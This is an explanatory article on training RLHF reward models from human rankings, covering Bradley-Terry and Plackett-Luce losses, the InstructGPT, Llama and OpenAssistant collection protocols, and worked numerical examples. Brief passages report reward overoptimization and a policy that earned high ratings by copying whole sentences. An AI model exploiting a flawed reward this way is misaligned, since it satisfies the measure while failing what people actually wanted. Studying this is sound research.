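# Training reward models from human rankings of several answers

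## What a reward model is and why people compare answers

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, an estimate of how good people would judge the answer to be. Developers train it on records of people choosing between answers, then train a language model to produce answers that it scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts to receive more reward in future. In a video game, the reward can be the points scored. Nobody has a formula for the quality of an answer to an open question, so developers estimate that quality from human judgments.

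### From a prompt to a trained model

A language model trained only on web text often just continues a prompt instead of answering it. For example, it may follow a question about the capital of France with the same question about Germany and Italy (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Developers therefore first train the model to imitate good answers that people have written. The resulting model is the starting *policy*. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action. Here, the policy is the language model being trained, which assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. Each answer is a random draw from that distribution, so two runs on the same prompt can produce different answers.

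The policy, the model being trained, produces several answers to a prompt, and people compare them. A second network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score answers, and its scores are then used to train the policy further.

A policy might produce four answers to the prompt "Why does bread dough have to rise before baking?" Answer A explains correctly, in three sentences, that yeast gives off gas and the dough traps it. Answer B gives the same explanation at four times the length. Answer C is true but vague, and answer D claims that rising kills the yeast. An annotator (a person who judges model answers for training data) reads all four and ranks them A, B, C, D. The developer usually breaks this ranking into the six pairs it implies, such as A over B and A over C.

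The reward model normally starts as a copy of a fine-tuned language model. The developer replaces the last layer, which produces probabilities for the next piece of text, with a small layer that outputs a single number. Training then adjusts the network's weights until its scores make the recorded choices probable, on this prompt and thousands of others. For example, the four answers might end up with scores of 1.5, 0.5, 0 and −2.

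An optimization algorithm then updates the policy. Most of the early work used proximal policy optimization (PPO). The algorithm runs the policy on prompts, gets the reward model's score for each answer, and adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. If the policy produces D again, the score of −2 lowers D's probability.

Once the reward model is trained, people no longer need to judge answers, which is much of the method's appeal. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI system that set the pattern for later work, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) lists about 33,000 prompts for training the reward model and another 31,000, with no human labels, for the final stage. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) had already pointed out that reinforcement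 learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could pay people to score. With a learned reward, people had to judge less than 1% of that experience.

### The KL penalty and best-of-n

Developers rarely let the policy chase the score freely. They subtract a charge for moving away from the starting policy, the KL penalty (after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another). The quantity that training maximizes is then, for each answer,

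reward model's score − β × log(new probability of the answer / starting probability of the answer)

where β sets how steep the charge is. An answer that has become twice as probable as it was at the start incurs a charge of 0.69β.

In the exact solution to this objective, an answer's new probability is proportional to its starting probability times exp(score/β). If the bread prompt had only these four possible answers, all equally likely at first, the policy would settle at the following probabilities (rounded).

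| Answer | Score | Start | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 25% | 62% | 84% |
| B | 0.5 | 25% | 23% | 11% |
| C | 0 | 25% | 14% | 4% |
| D | −2 | 25% | 2% | under 1% |

Real training only approximates this, over a space of answers too large to list.

The penalty serves more than one purpose. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used it to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on, since the scores are less trustworthy elsewhere. (Pushing a score so far that the answers get worse is called overoptimization.) Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked people to judge only the style of a text and relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and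 on topic, so the reward model covered only part of the task.

A developer can also use the reward model without changing the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n answers, the reward model scores each one, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. With the four bread answers, n is 4 and the user sees A. The drawback is that the policy must generate n answers every time. In rejection sampling, a related technique, the developer picks answers in a similar way and then fine-tunes the policy on them.

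### What the scores mean

The link between scores and choices comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical assumption about paired comparisons. Write r(A) for the score of answer A. The probability that a person prefers A to B is then

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

which is another way of saying that the gap r(A) − r(B) equals the log-odds of preferring A. In the example A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, a gap of 1. Since exp(−1) is about 0.37, the probability is 1/1.37, or 73%. Equal scores give 50%. The gap of 2 between C and D gives 88%, and the gap of 3.5 between A and D gives 97%. Christiano and colleagues liken the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other. A reward gap of 1 corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

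The formula depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding 10 to every score leaves every prediction unchanged, so a score of 1.5 has no meaning until someone chooses a zero point. For InstructGPT, OpenAI shifted the scores so that the answers written by its annotators averaged zero. Because annotators only compare answers to the same prompt, their choices also don't determine how scores on one prompt should compare with scores on another.

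A large gap means that people reliably choose one answer over the other, but the preferred answer may be only slightly better. If every annotator preferred a clean copy of some answer to a copy with one misspelling, the best-fitting gap between the two would be infinite, and the gap in practice would depend on when training stopped and on what the network had learned from other prompts. People sometimes choose wrongly even when one answer is clearly better, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. Under that assumption, the predicted probability never exceeds 95%, and a gap of 1 predicts 71% instead of the 73% given by the plain formula.

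### Why comparisons and not marks

RLHF suits tasks that are easier to judge than to specify. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and nobody knows how to write that function. Demonstrating the task doesn't work either when the robot's body is nothing like a human's. But a person can watch two short clips and say which looks closer to what they had in mind. The researchers used 900 such judgments, given in under an hour, to train a simulated one-legged robot to do repeated backflips.

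Annotators rank the answers instead of marking them out of ten because people use a scale differently. Suppose one annotator gives the bread answers 9, 8, 7 and 3, and a stricter one gives the same answers 6, 5, 4 and 1. They agree on the order, but a network trained on the pooled marks would have to fit both a 9 and a 6 for the same answer. If the two annotators had marked different prompts, the network could learn the difference in strictness as a difference in quality. A ranking avoids this problem because it records only the order.

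Developers said they asked for comparisons because people gave them more consistently than scores. Ziegler and colleagues reported that in early experiments people found it hard to make consistent fine distinctions when asked for an absolute number. Christiano and colleagues found consistent comparisons much easier to get than consistent scores, especially on the simulated robots. Both are observations from practice. Christiano and colleagues also tested the two formats against each other, but they took the scores from the task's true reward function instead of from people, so the test gives little evidence about how inconsistently people score.

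A drawback of comparisons is that an ordering does not record whether A was far better than B or barely better. Longer lists of answers do save effort, however, because people can read and understand a prompt once and then judge several answers to it. Ziegler and colleagues showed people four answers at a time for this reason.

### A short history

The statistical methods for turning comparisons into scores are much older than neural networks. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that each thing a person judges produces an impression that fluctuates around a fixed average, and that the person picks the thing whose impression is stronger at that moment. A statistician can then estimate the distance between the averages for A and B from how often people pick A over B. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published a method for rating players from tournament results in 1929, and Ralph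 Bradley and Milton Terry presented the Bradley-Terry model in 1952. The later Plackett-Luce model extends it from pairs to whole rankings.

Reinforcement learning from human judgments began with smaller problems. In TAMER, which Lambert counts among the first systems with an approach like today's, people scored an agent's individual actions. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues combined comparisons with deep neural networks. Annotators compared pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, from Atari games and simulated robots. On the robot tasks, training with 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward.

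Ziegler and colleagues brought the method to language models in 2019, with a version of GPT-2. They trained it on 5,000 human choices, each among four continuations of a text, and people then preferred its output to the original model's 86% of the time. A year later Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones in 61% of comparisons, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. InstructGPT followed in 2022 and extended the method from single tasks to the range of requests customers sent to OpenAI's models. Annotators preferred the output of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to that of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI then said it had trained ChatGPT with the same methods, apart from slight differences in data collection.

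RLHF with a separate reward model is no longer the only method in use. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert describes RLHF as one part of a longer training sequence that also includes reinforcement learning on problems, such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Some developers also skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the preference pairs. Human preferences still matter most where there is no answer to check, such as for style and other qualities that are hard to measure.

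### A measurement or a vote

Thurstone's model gives each item one true position and treats disagreement as noise around it. Much of the language of reward modeling reflects the same assumption. Lambert calls observed preferences under Bradley-Terry "a noisy reflection" of underlying strengths, and Christiano and colleagues explicitly treat random answers as errors. But Ziegler and colleagues had already noticed that their comparisons had no unambiguous right answer, and that people who understood the task in the same way and tried to be consistent still disagreed. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* claims only that training aligns InstructGPT with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the annotators and researchers, and not with any broader notion of human values.

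Suppose 100 annotators compare bread answers A and B, and 73 prefer A. The Bradley-Terry model fits a score gap of about 1, whatever the reason for the split. A may be better by a standard all the annotators hold, and 27 of them read carelessly. The score is then a noisy measurement of a quality they agree on, and more annotators and more care would bring it closer to the truth. Or 73 of them may like short explanations and 27 long ones, with nobody making a mistake. In that case the score is the result of a vote among people who want different things. It depends on whom the developer hired, and a policy trained hard on it will give short answers to everybody.

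## How developers have collected rankings

### The InstructGPT protocol

To collect rankings for InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies human-labeled data. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI kept the team small so that researchers could stay in close contact with contractors who did the work full-time. The researchers used a shared chat room to answer questions about hard cases.

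Applicants first took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked several answers to a prompt by overall quality, and wrote their own answers to sensitive prompts. The researchers did the same flagging and ranking, and looked for applicants who agreed with them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* gives soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on both tasks and a score of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so it also asked applicants for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. A test like this favors people who share the researchers' standards. The screening may not have made much difference here, since unscreened contractors from the same vendors agreed with one another at least as often as the screened ones did.

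The reward model's training set contains 33,207 prompts. Customers wrote 26,584 of them, mostly in the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models, and contractors wrote the other 6,623. Nearly half of the customers' prompts asked for a piece of writing, such as a story. More than 96% of the whole dataset was in English. The contractors who ranked the answers had to infer what the customer wanted without seeing where the answer would be used.

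For each prompt, a contractor judged 4 to 9 answers. Taking the answers one at a time, the contractor first rated each one's overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction, contained violent content or gave harmful advice. (OpenAI had earlier asked whether an answer was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because contractors had to speculate about how somebody would use the text.) The contractor then saw all the answers together and ranked them from best to worst. OpenAI encouraged ties between answers of similar quality.

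OpenAI trained the reward model only on the rankings and used the ratings and yes-or-no labels to evaluate finished models. Rating first made the contractor consider each answer separately before ranking them. To save money, OpenAI had most comparisons judged by only one contractor each.

### What one ranking yields

A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of answers the annotator has to read.

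| Answers read | Pairs | Pairs per answer read | Neighboring pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 9 | 36 | 4 | 8 |

Collecting six pairs one at a time, each on a new prompt, would take six prompts and twelve answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* says that OpenAI used longer lists to speed up collection. Without ties, OpenAI's 33,207 prompts would yield about 199,000 pairs if every list had four answers and about 1.2 million if every list had nine.

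But 36 pairs from one ranking carry much less evidence than 36 separate judgments. If an annotator ranks the four answers about bread dough A, B, C, D, then putting A above B, B above C and C above D already settles the other three pairs. Six separate judgments could come out in 64 ways, including contradictory ones such as A over B, B over C and C over A, while a ranking of four answers has only 24 possible orders. For nine answers, a ranking holds at most about 18.5 bits of information, compared with up to 36 bits for 36 separate judgments (a bit is the information in a yes-or-no choice where both answers are equally likely). A ranking also hides inconsistency, because the annotator has to put the answers in a single order even if their judgments on separate pairs would have contradicted each other.

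One mistake can also produce several wrong pairs. Suppose an annotator wrongly believes that rising kills the yeast, and so ranks the answers D, A, B, C. Misjudging that one answer puts three wrong pairs into the data. In a list of nine, misplacing one answer can produce eight wrong pairs. All the pairs from a list, however long, come from one person's reading of one prompt, so they don't show how a second annotator would have ranked the answers. OpenAI's reward model overfitted when these correlated pairs were shuffled during training, so OpenAI then kept all the pairs from each prompt together.

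A developer who wants to learn about more kinds of request therefore still has to collect more prompts, however long the lists are.

### Picking one of four, and comparing two

Ziegler and colleagues asked annotators from Scale AI to read four texts and pick the best. Each choice gives three pairwise comparisons, because the chosen text is preferred to each of the others, but it leaves the order of the other three unknown. The annotators learned the task from written instructions and about 100 comparisons that the researchers had already judged. To measure agreement, the researchers sent 5% of the questions to five different people.

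Ziegler and colleagues collected judgments of summaries while the policy was still training. Annotators kept receiving output from the latest policy, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times. This made it hard to maintain quality, because by the time Scale identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have been trained on that person's choices. The researchers concluded that it would be better to collect a batch, train on it, and then collect the next.

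Stiennon and colleagues collected comparisons in batches and showed annotators two summaries at a time. Before reading the Reddit post, annotators wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that someone who had read the post might miss. They then read the post and marked a nine-point scale, from confident that one summary was better to confident that the other was. The researchers paid by the hour, gave each annotator some questions from a shared pool, and dismissed the weakest performers. Each pair took far more attention than a pair derived from a long ranking.

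Meta also used pairs for its Llama models. For *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) had annotators write a prompt and choose between two answers, usually from different versions of the model. The annotators also said whether their choice was significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (or that they were unsure). The researchers preferred pairs to other formats mainly because pairs let them collect a wider variety of prompts. They collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and safety.

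For Llama 3, annotators could also improve the answer they had chosen, either by editing it themselves or by telling the model what to change. Some prompts therefore had three ranked answers, with the edited one first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*).

### Merging several people's rankings

OpenAssistant was an open project to build a chat assistant from volunteers' work, and more than 13,500 people contributed. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) explains that volunteers wrote both the prompts and the replies, and other volunteers dragged the replies to each message into order of preference. The settings changed during the project, and those in the appendix allow at most two replies to a message, so a ranking under those settings compares only two replies.

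Several volunteers ranked each set of replies independently, because the organizers thought individual preferences varied too much to rely on one person. To merge the rankings, the project used a variant of ranked pairs, a voting rule that Nicolaus Tideman published in 1987. The rule counts how many people prefer each answer in every pair. It then goes through the pairs from the largest majority to the smallest, and accepts each majority's preference unless it contradicts those already accepted.

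Suppose seven volunteers rank three of the bread answers. Three rank them A, B, C; two rank them B, C, A; and two rank them C, A, B. Five volunteers prefer A to B, five prefer B to C, and four prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle. The rule accepts the two majorities of five, skips the majority of four, and returns the order A, B, C, even though four of the seven volunteers ranked C above A.

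When OpenAI's contractors preferred different answers, InstructGPT's training set kept their conflicting choices, and the reward model had to fit a compromise between them. OpenAssistant uses a vote to merge the rankings into one order before training. This removes some individual error, but it also removes the record of disagreement, so a reward model trained on the merged order cannot distinguish a four-to-three majority from a unanimous choice.

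### Where the answers come from

Annotators can rank only the answers they are shown. For InstructGPT, most of these answers came from models trained to imitate written answers, and some came from policies that OpenAI had already trained with reinforcement learning. Stiennon and colleagues mixed summaries from many versions of their policy with human-written summaries and summaries selected by best-of-n sampling. They had no systematic plan and chose whatever seemed most useful at the time.

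Ziegler and colleagues compared reward models trained only on the starting model's answers with ones that also learned from the improving policy's answers. The first kind did as well as the second on the style tasks. On summaries, the second kind gave better results, although the researchers warned that training runs varied a lot. This is probably because scores become less trustworthy as the policy moves away from its starting point, which is also the reason for the KL penalty.

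In OpenAssistant, people wrote the answers that were ranked, but the reward model later had to score answers from a language model. Reinforcement learning improved the project's models less consistently than it did InstructGPT. Kilcher and colleagues suspect that this mismatch is part of the reason, but they had not yet tested this by collecting rankings of their own models' answers.

### What the instructions put first

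OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when they ranked answers for training. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because those were what it really cared about. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* explains that doing so in training would have meant deciding when a model should refuse a request, which OpenAI left to later work. The instructions in the appendix are the ones for the evaluations, so they don't show the priorities used in training.

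OpenAI's evaluation instructions let contractors use their judgment. They could prefer a much more helpful answer that was only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the subject was high-stakes, such as medicine or law. For borderline cases, OpenAI suggested they ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

OpenAssistant's guidelines put factual accuracy and helpfulness first. Volunteers were to rank a reply that admitted to not knowing the answer below a correct reply and above an incorrect one, so an honest "I don't know" would outrank the false answer D. They were also to mark down replies that buried the information under superfluous detail, and not to rank by length or by their personal beliefs. Stiennon and colleagues listed their criteria for summaries in rough order of weight, with accuracy third, after capturing the essence of the post and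 being clear.

An omission in the instructions can matter as much as a stated priority. Ziegler and colleagues told annotators to penalize inaccurate and repetitive summaries, but didn't mention copying. Copied sentences are usually accurate and quick to check. The trained policy copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Annotators preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% of the time for news articles. The researchers took this as a sign that annotators were not judging the quality they had in mind, and admitted that they had failed to catch the problem.

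OpenAI similarly suspected that InstructGPT sometimes gave long, hedging answers to simple questions because it had asked contractors to reward humility about what the model knew. Neither team collected the same comparisons again under different instructions, which would have settled the cause.

### Who does the ranking

Of the 19 OpenAI contractors who answered a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35. The customers whose prompts they judged were also an unusual group, because for most of the project OpenAI admitted them from a waiting list that had started with its own employees.

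The volunteers who answered OpenAssistant's open call were not a cross-section of the public. In a survey of 270 contributors, 89.1% were male and the median age was 26. The organizers recruited respondents through the project's chat server, so active members were probably more likely to answer. A small number of enthusiasts also did a large share of the work, so their preferences counted for more. Volunteers earned points and places on a leaderboard instead of pay, and the writer of a reply earned more points when others ranked it highly.

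### Ties and skipped prompts

OpenAI's contractors could mark ties, but OpenAI left tied pairs out of training. If a contractor ties B and C in the bread example, five of the six pairs remain. If a contractor sorts nine answers into three tied groups of three, 27 of the 36 pairs remain. Leaving out ties means the reward model gets no direct evidence that the tied answers deserve similar scores.

Ziegler and colleagues required annotators to pick one text even if two seemed equally good, so the data could contain random choices recorded as preferences. Llama 2's annotators also had to choose, but they could use the lowest level of the strength scale to show that the choice meant little. OpenAssistant's volunteers could mark all the replies to a message as factually incorrect. A ranking alone would identify the least bad reply without showing that all of them were wrong.

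OpenAI also told contractors to skip prompts whose purpose was very unclear and, generally, those that required expertise they lacked. This avoids guesswork, but it leaves the least data on the specialized questions that contractors knew least about.

### Human rankings beside newer sources of reward

Human preferences are now one source of reward among several. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese developer DeepSeek combined rewards to train a reasoning model. DeepSeek used rules to check answers to mathematics and coding problems, and reward models to score answers to general requests. For the helpfulness reward model, it used another of its language models instead of human annotators to compare pairs of answers.

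Rubrics are one option between checking whether an answer is correct and asking which answer is better overall. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues gave each prompt its own list of criteria and had a language model grade answers against it. For the bread question, a criterion might be that the answer mentions gas from the yeast. A rubric makes the standard explicit, but a person or model still has to choose the criteria and decide how much each one counts.

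Developers still collect human comparisons, often between pairs of answers. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released more than 40,000 examples in which people compared two answers and said how strongly they preferred one. None of these three projects from 2025 relied on people ranking long lists, as InstructGPT's contractors did. Three projects are too few to show that the format has died out, because commercial developers reveal little about their data. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI declined to describe how it had built the dataset or trained the model, citing competition and safety.

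OpenAI's account of InstructGPT is unusually detailed, but it omits information that affects how to interpret the data. OpenAI reports that contractors ranked 4 to 9 answers per prompt, but not how many prompts had each number of answers. It describes the total number of pairs only as an order of magnitude larger than the number of prompts, and does not report what share of pairs were ties. It also did not release the rankings, so outside researchers cannot check how often a contractor's choices depended on the length of the answers, their order on the page, or who the contractor was.

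## How a ranked list becomes a training loss

A neural network trains by reducing a loss, a single number that grows as the network's predictions get worse. Developers have two main ways to turn a ranking into a loss. One is to split the ranking into pairs and apply the Bradley-Terry model to every pair, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. The other, often called listwise fitting, is to fit the whole list at once with the Plackett-Luce model.

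### Two losses for the same ranking

In both methods, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's choice. The loss is 0 when that probability is 100%, 0.69 when it is 50% and 2.30 when it is 10%.

Rank breaking replaces a ranking of K answers with the K(K−1)/2 pairs it implies. The Bradley-Terry formula gives a probability for each pair, and the loss for the ranking is the average over the pairs:

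loss = −[sum over all pairs of log P(higher-ranked answer over lower-ranked answer)] / [K(K−1)/2]

Dividing each prompt's summed loss by its number of answer pairs gives every prompt the same weight. Without this division, a list of nine answers would contribute 36 terms to the total and a list of four would contribute six.

The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices. The annotator picks the best of the K answers, then the best of those that remain, and continues until one is left. At each step, the probability of picking an answer is proportional to the exponential of its reward. Writing a for exp(r(A)), b for exp(r(B)) and so on, the probability of the ranking A, B, C, D is

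P(A, B, C, D) = a/(a + b + c + d) × b/(b + c + d) × c/(c + d)

The last answer needs no factor, since the annotator has nothing left to choose. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the loss has one term for each choice.

With two answers there is a single choice, and its probability is a/(a + b), the Bradley-Terry formula. The two methods therefore differ only when K > 2.

### Four answers, worked through

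Suppose that, partway through training, the reward model gives the bread answers A, B, C and D scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 (rounder numbers than before, for easier arithmetic). The annotator ranked them in the same order. The Plackett-Luce calculation is as follows.

| Choice | Answers left | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A, B, C, D | 7.39 / 11.48 = 0.644 | 0.44 |
| B | B, C, D | 2.72 / 4.09 = 0.665 | 0.41 |
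| C | C, D | 1 / 1.37 = 0.731 | 0.31 |

The three probabilities multiply to 0.313, and the loss is 1.16. A model that scored all four answers equally would give each of the 24 possible orders a probability of 1/24, for a loss of 3.18.

Rank breaking instead uses the gap in each of the six pairs. Three pairs have a gap of 1 and a loss of 0.313 each (the match with the probability above is a coincidence). Two have a gap of 2 and a loss of 0.127 each, and the pair of A and D has a gap of 3 and a loss of 0.049. The six losses sum to 1.24, so the average is 0.21.

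The totals of 1.16 and 1.24 differ because they refer to different events. A loss of 1.24 corresponds to a probability of 0.289 that six independent judgments would all agree with the order A, B, C, D. The pairwise calculation also assigns some probability to judgments that contradict each other, which a ranking cannot contain. A lower total under Plackett-Luce therefore doesn't mean that it fits better.

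### Which pairs move the scores most

Training follows the gradient to adjust the network in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. For one pair of answers, if the model gave the annotator's choice a probability P, training pushes the preferred answer's score up and the other's down, each with strength 1 − P. The push is therefore largest when the model was most confident in the answer the annotator rejected.

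| Preferred answer's score minus the other's | Loss | Push |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| −3 | 3.05 | 0.95 |

Suppose the annotator had ranked the answers B, A, C, D while the model's scores stayed at 2, 1, 0 and −1. The model now orders one of the six pairs, A and B, differently from the annotator, and that pair supplies nearly half of the total push (0.73 out of 1.55). The push from a single pair can never exceed 1, so even a pair the model gets badly wrong counts at most twice as much as a pair with equal scores. The push is just as strong if the annotator made a mistake and the model was right.

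The Plackett-Luce gradient also splits into pairs, as shown by the formulas in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023). The push on a pair is the probability the model assigned to the lower-ranked answer when the annotator chose the higher-ranked one. Early in the list, several rivals share that probability, so each gets less of it. For the ranking A, B, C, D with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the pushes compare as follows, before rank breaking divides by six.

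| Pair | Rank breaking | Plackett-Luce |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| A over C | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| A over D | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| B over C | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| B over D | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| C over D | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The difference is small here and grows with the length of the list. When nine answers have equal scores, as at the start of training, rank breaking pushes the scores in every pair apart with strength 1/2. Plackett-Luce pushes each pair that includes the top answer with strength 1/9, and the pair of the two worst answers with strength 1/2. Rank breaking gives the best answer much more influence because it treats that answer's eight pairs as eight separate judgments, while Plackett-Luce treats picking the best of nine as one.

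### One prompt, one batch element

Networks train on small groups of examples, called batches, and update their weights after each one. The obvious way to use rank breaking is to shuffle the pairs from all the prompts together and divide them into batches. When OpenAI tried this, the reward model overfit in a single pass over the data, meaning that it learned the particular training examples at the expense of predicting new ones.

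*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* attributes the overfitting to repetition. Each answer in a list of nine belongs to eight pairs. Shuffling puts those pairs in different batches, so the same answer can contribute to eight separate updates in a single pass. OpenAI's reward models already tended to overfit when trained on the data more than once, and training on shuffled pairs repeated each answer much as several passes would. After a few updates, the model can recognize the exact text of a winning answer and predict the results of its remaining pairs without learning anything about what makes an answer good.

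OpenAI fixed this by treating all the pairs from one prompt as a single batch element. The network scores each of the K answers, the training program computes the K(K−1)/2 differences between pairs of scores, and all of them contribute to the same update. This stopped the overfitting and greatly improved accuracy and loss on held-out comparisons.

This also saves computation. A reward model scores each answer from the prompt and that answer alone, so four scores are enough to calculate all six gaps between them. For a list of nine, the network processes each answer once instead of once for each of the eight pairs it belongs to. Running the large network takes nearly all the computation in training, and subtracting the scores takes almost none.

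The remedy changes when the weights are updated but leaves the loss formula the same. For fixed weights, the six pairs produce the same total gradient whether they are processed together or separately. Fitting Plackett-Luce groups the answers automatically, because its denominators use the scores of all the remaining answers at once. Any experiment that compares Plackett-Luce with shuffled pairs would therefore mix the effect of the formula with the effect of the batching.

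### Why treating dependent pairs as independent can still work

Rank breaking treats the six pairs from a ranking of four answers as separate judgments, even though they all come from the same ranking. It can still find the right rewards because, under Plackett-Luce, each pair on its own follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly.

In the bread example, B and C have true rewards of 1 and 0. At any step where both are still on the list, the annotator's chances of picking B and C are in the ratio exp(1) to exp(0), whatever else is on the list. So B ranks above C with probability 2.72/3.72, or 73%, the same as if the annotator had seen only those two. The average loss for a pair is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true one, so with enough data the true rewards minimize the loss for every pair at once. Dependence between pairs makes the estimate less precise but doesn't change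 the rewards it approaches as the data grows.

Zhu and colleagues turned this into a guarantee. They assumed that annotators follow the Plackett-Luce model and that the true reward is linear, a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and answer:

r(prompt, answer) = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θ_dφ_d

The features φ are fixed, and training finds only the d weights θ. For a language model, the features could be the numbers that the network produces just before its last layer, and training would then change only that last layer. Under these assumptions, both methods converge to the true weights in the directions that the comparisons cover. The error bound for rank breaking shrinks with the square root of the number of rankings, so halving the bound takes four times as many rankings.

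The bounds also depend on how far apart the rewards can be. If one answer is nearly certain to beat another, seeing it win reveals little about the size of the gap between their rewards. The information in one comparison is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the probability that the first answer wins. This product is 0.25 for two equal answers, 0.20 for a gap of 1 and only 0.045 for a gap of 3.

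OpenAI trained the features of InstructGPT's reward model as well as its last layer, which the linear assumption does not allow. Zhu and colleagues show that with unlimited data, the true reward still minimizes the rank-breaking loss when the reward is nonlinear, if the network can represent it. With limited data, their error bound is weaker for nonlinear rewards because it includes a term that does not vanish as the number of comparisons grows. They leave removing that term as an open problem.

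### How much a ranking is worth

Both methods converge, but Zhu and colleagues prove that the full Plackett-Luce likelihood has lower asymptotic variance, so with many rankings its estimates vary less around the true values. This is a standard result for maximum likelihood, which uses the actual probability of the data, whereas rank breaking multiplies the probabilities of the pairs as if they were independent.

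A simulation tested the prediction with lists of four and nine answers, random rewards built from three features, and between 10 and 500 rankings. Both errors fell as the number of rankings grew. The full likelihood had the smaller error, and the difference was larger for lists of nine.

Their variance formulas also give a rough estimate of the size of the advantage. In the simplest case, all K answers are equally good and each has its own reward to estimate, with no shared features. The variance is then proportional to (K−1)/(K−H) for Plackett-Luce, where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, and to 4(K+1)/(3K) for rank breaking. Independent comparisons that cover every pair once would give 4/K. These expressions give the following figures.

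| Answers in the list | Pairs | Worth in independent comparisons, Plackett-Luce | Worth in independent comparisons, rank breaking | Extra rankings that rank breaking needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 6% |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 10.8 | 14% |

If all nine answers have equal rewards, ranking them is worth about 11 or 12 separate comparisons, not the 36 pairs the ranking contains. Breaking the ranking into pairs loses some of that value, but a developer could make up the loss with 14% more rankings. These figures would change with unequal rewards, and they depend on annotators ranking nine answers as reliably as they compare two. Zhu and colleagues restrict their theory to short lists because people struggle to compare many things at once, and they cite advice to offer no more than seven options, whereas InstructGPT's lists had up to nine.

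The advantage of the full likelihood is proven only in the limit of many rankings. For limited data, Zhu and colleagues proved a bound for Plackett-Luce that worsens as the list grows, while their bound for rank breaking does not. They suspect the difference comes from a loose proof rather than a real weakness of the method, and their simulations support this.

### When the highest-scoring answer is a bad choice

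A fitted reward can be accurate on the comparisons in the data and still give a bad answer the highest score. Zhu and colleagues prove this with a counterexample of four answers that differ in two features. The version below gives those features everyday labels.

| Answer | Contains a joke | Gives an example | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joke and example | yes | yes | −0.9 |
| Joke only | yes | no | −1 |
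| Plain | no | no | 0 |
| Example only | no | yes | 0.1 |

A joke lowers an answer's reward by 1 point, and an example raises it by 0.1. Annotators compare the two answers with jokes many times, but compare the joke-only answer with the plain one just once. The repeated comparisons measure the value of an example very precisely, but the estimated value of a joke depends entirely on the single comparison, in which the annotator has a 27% chance of preferring the joke. If that happens, adding a joke raises the fitted reward. A policy that always gives the answer with the highest fitted reward then tells jokes and loses at least 1 point compared with the best answer.

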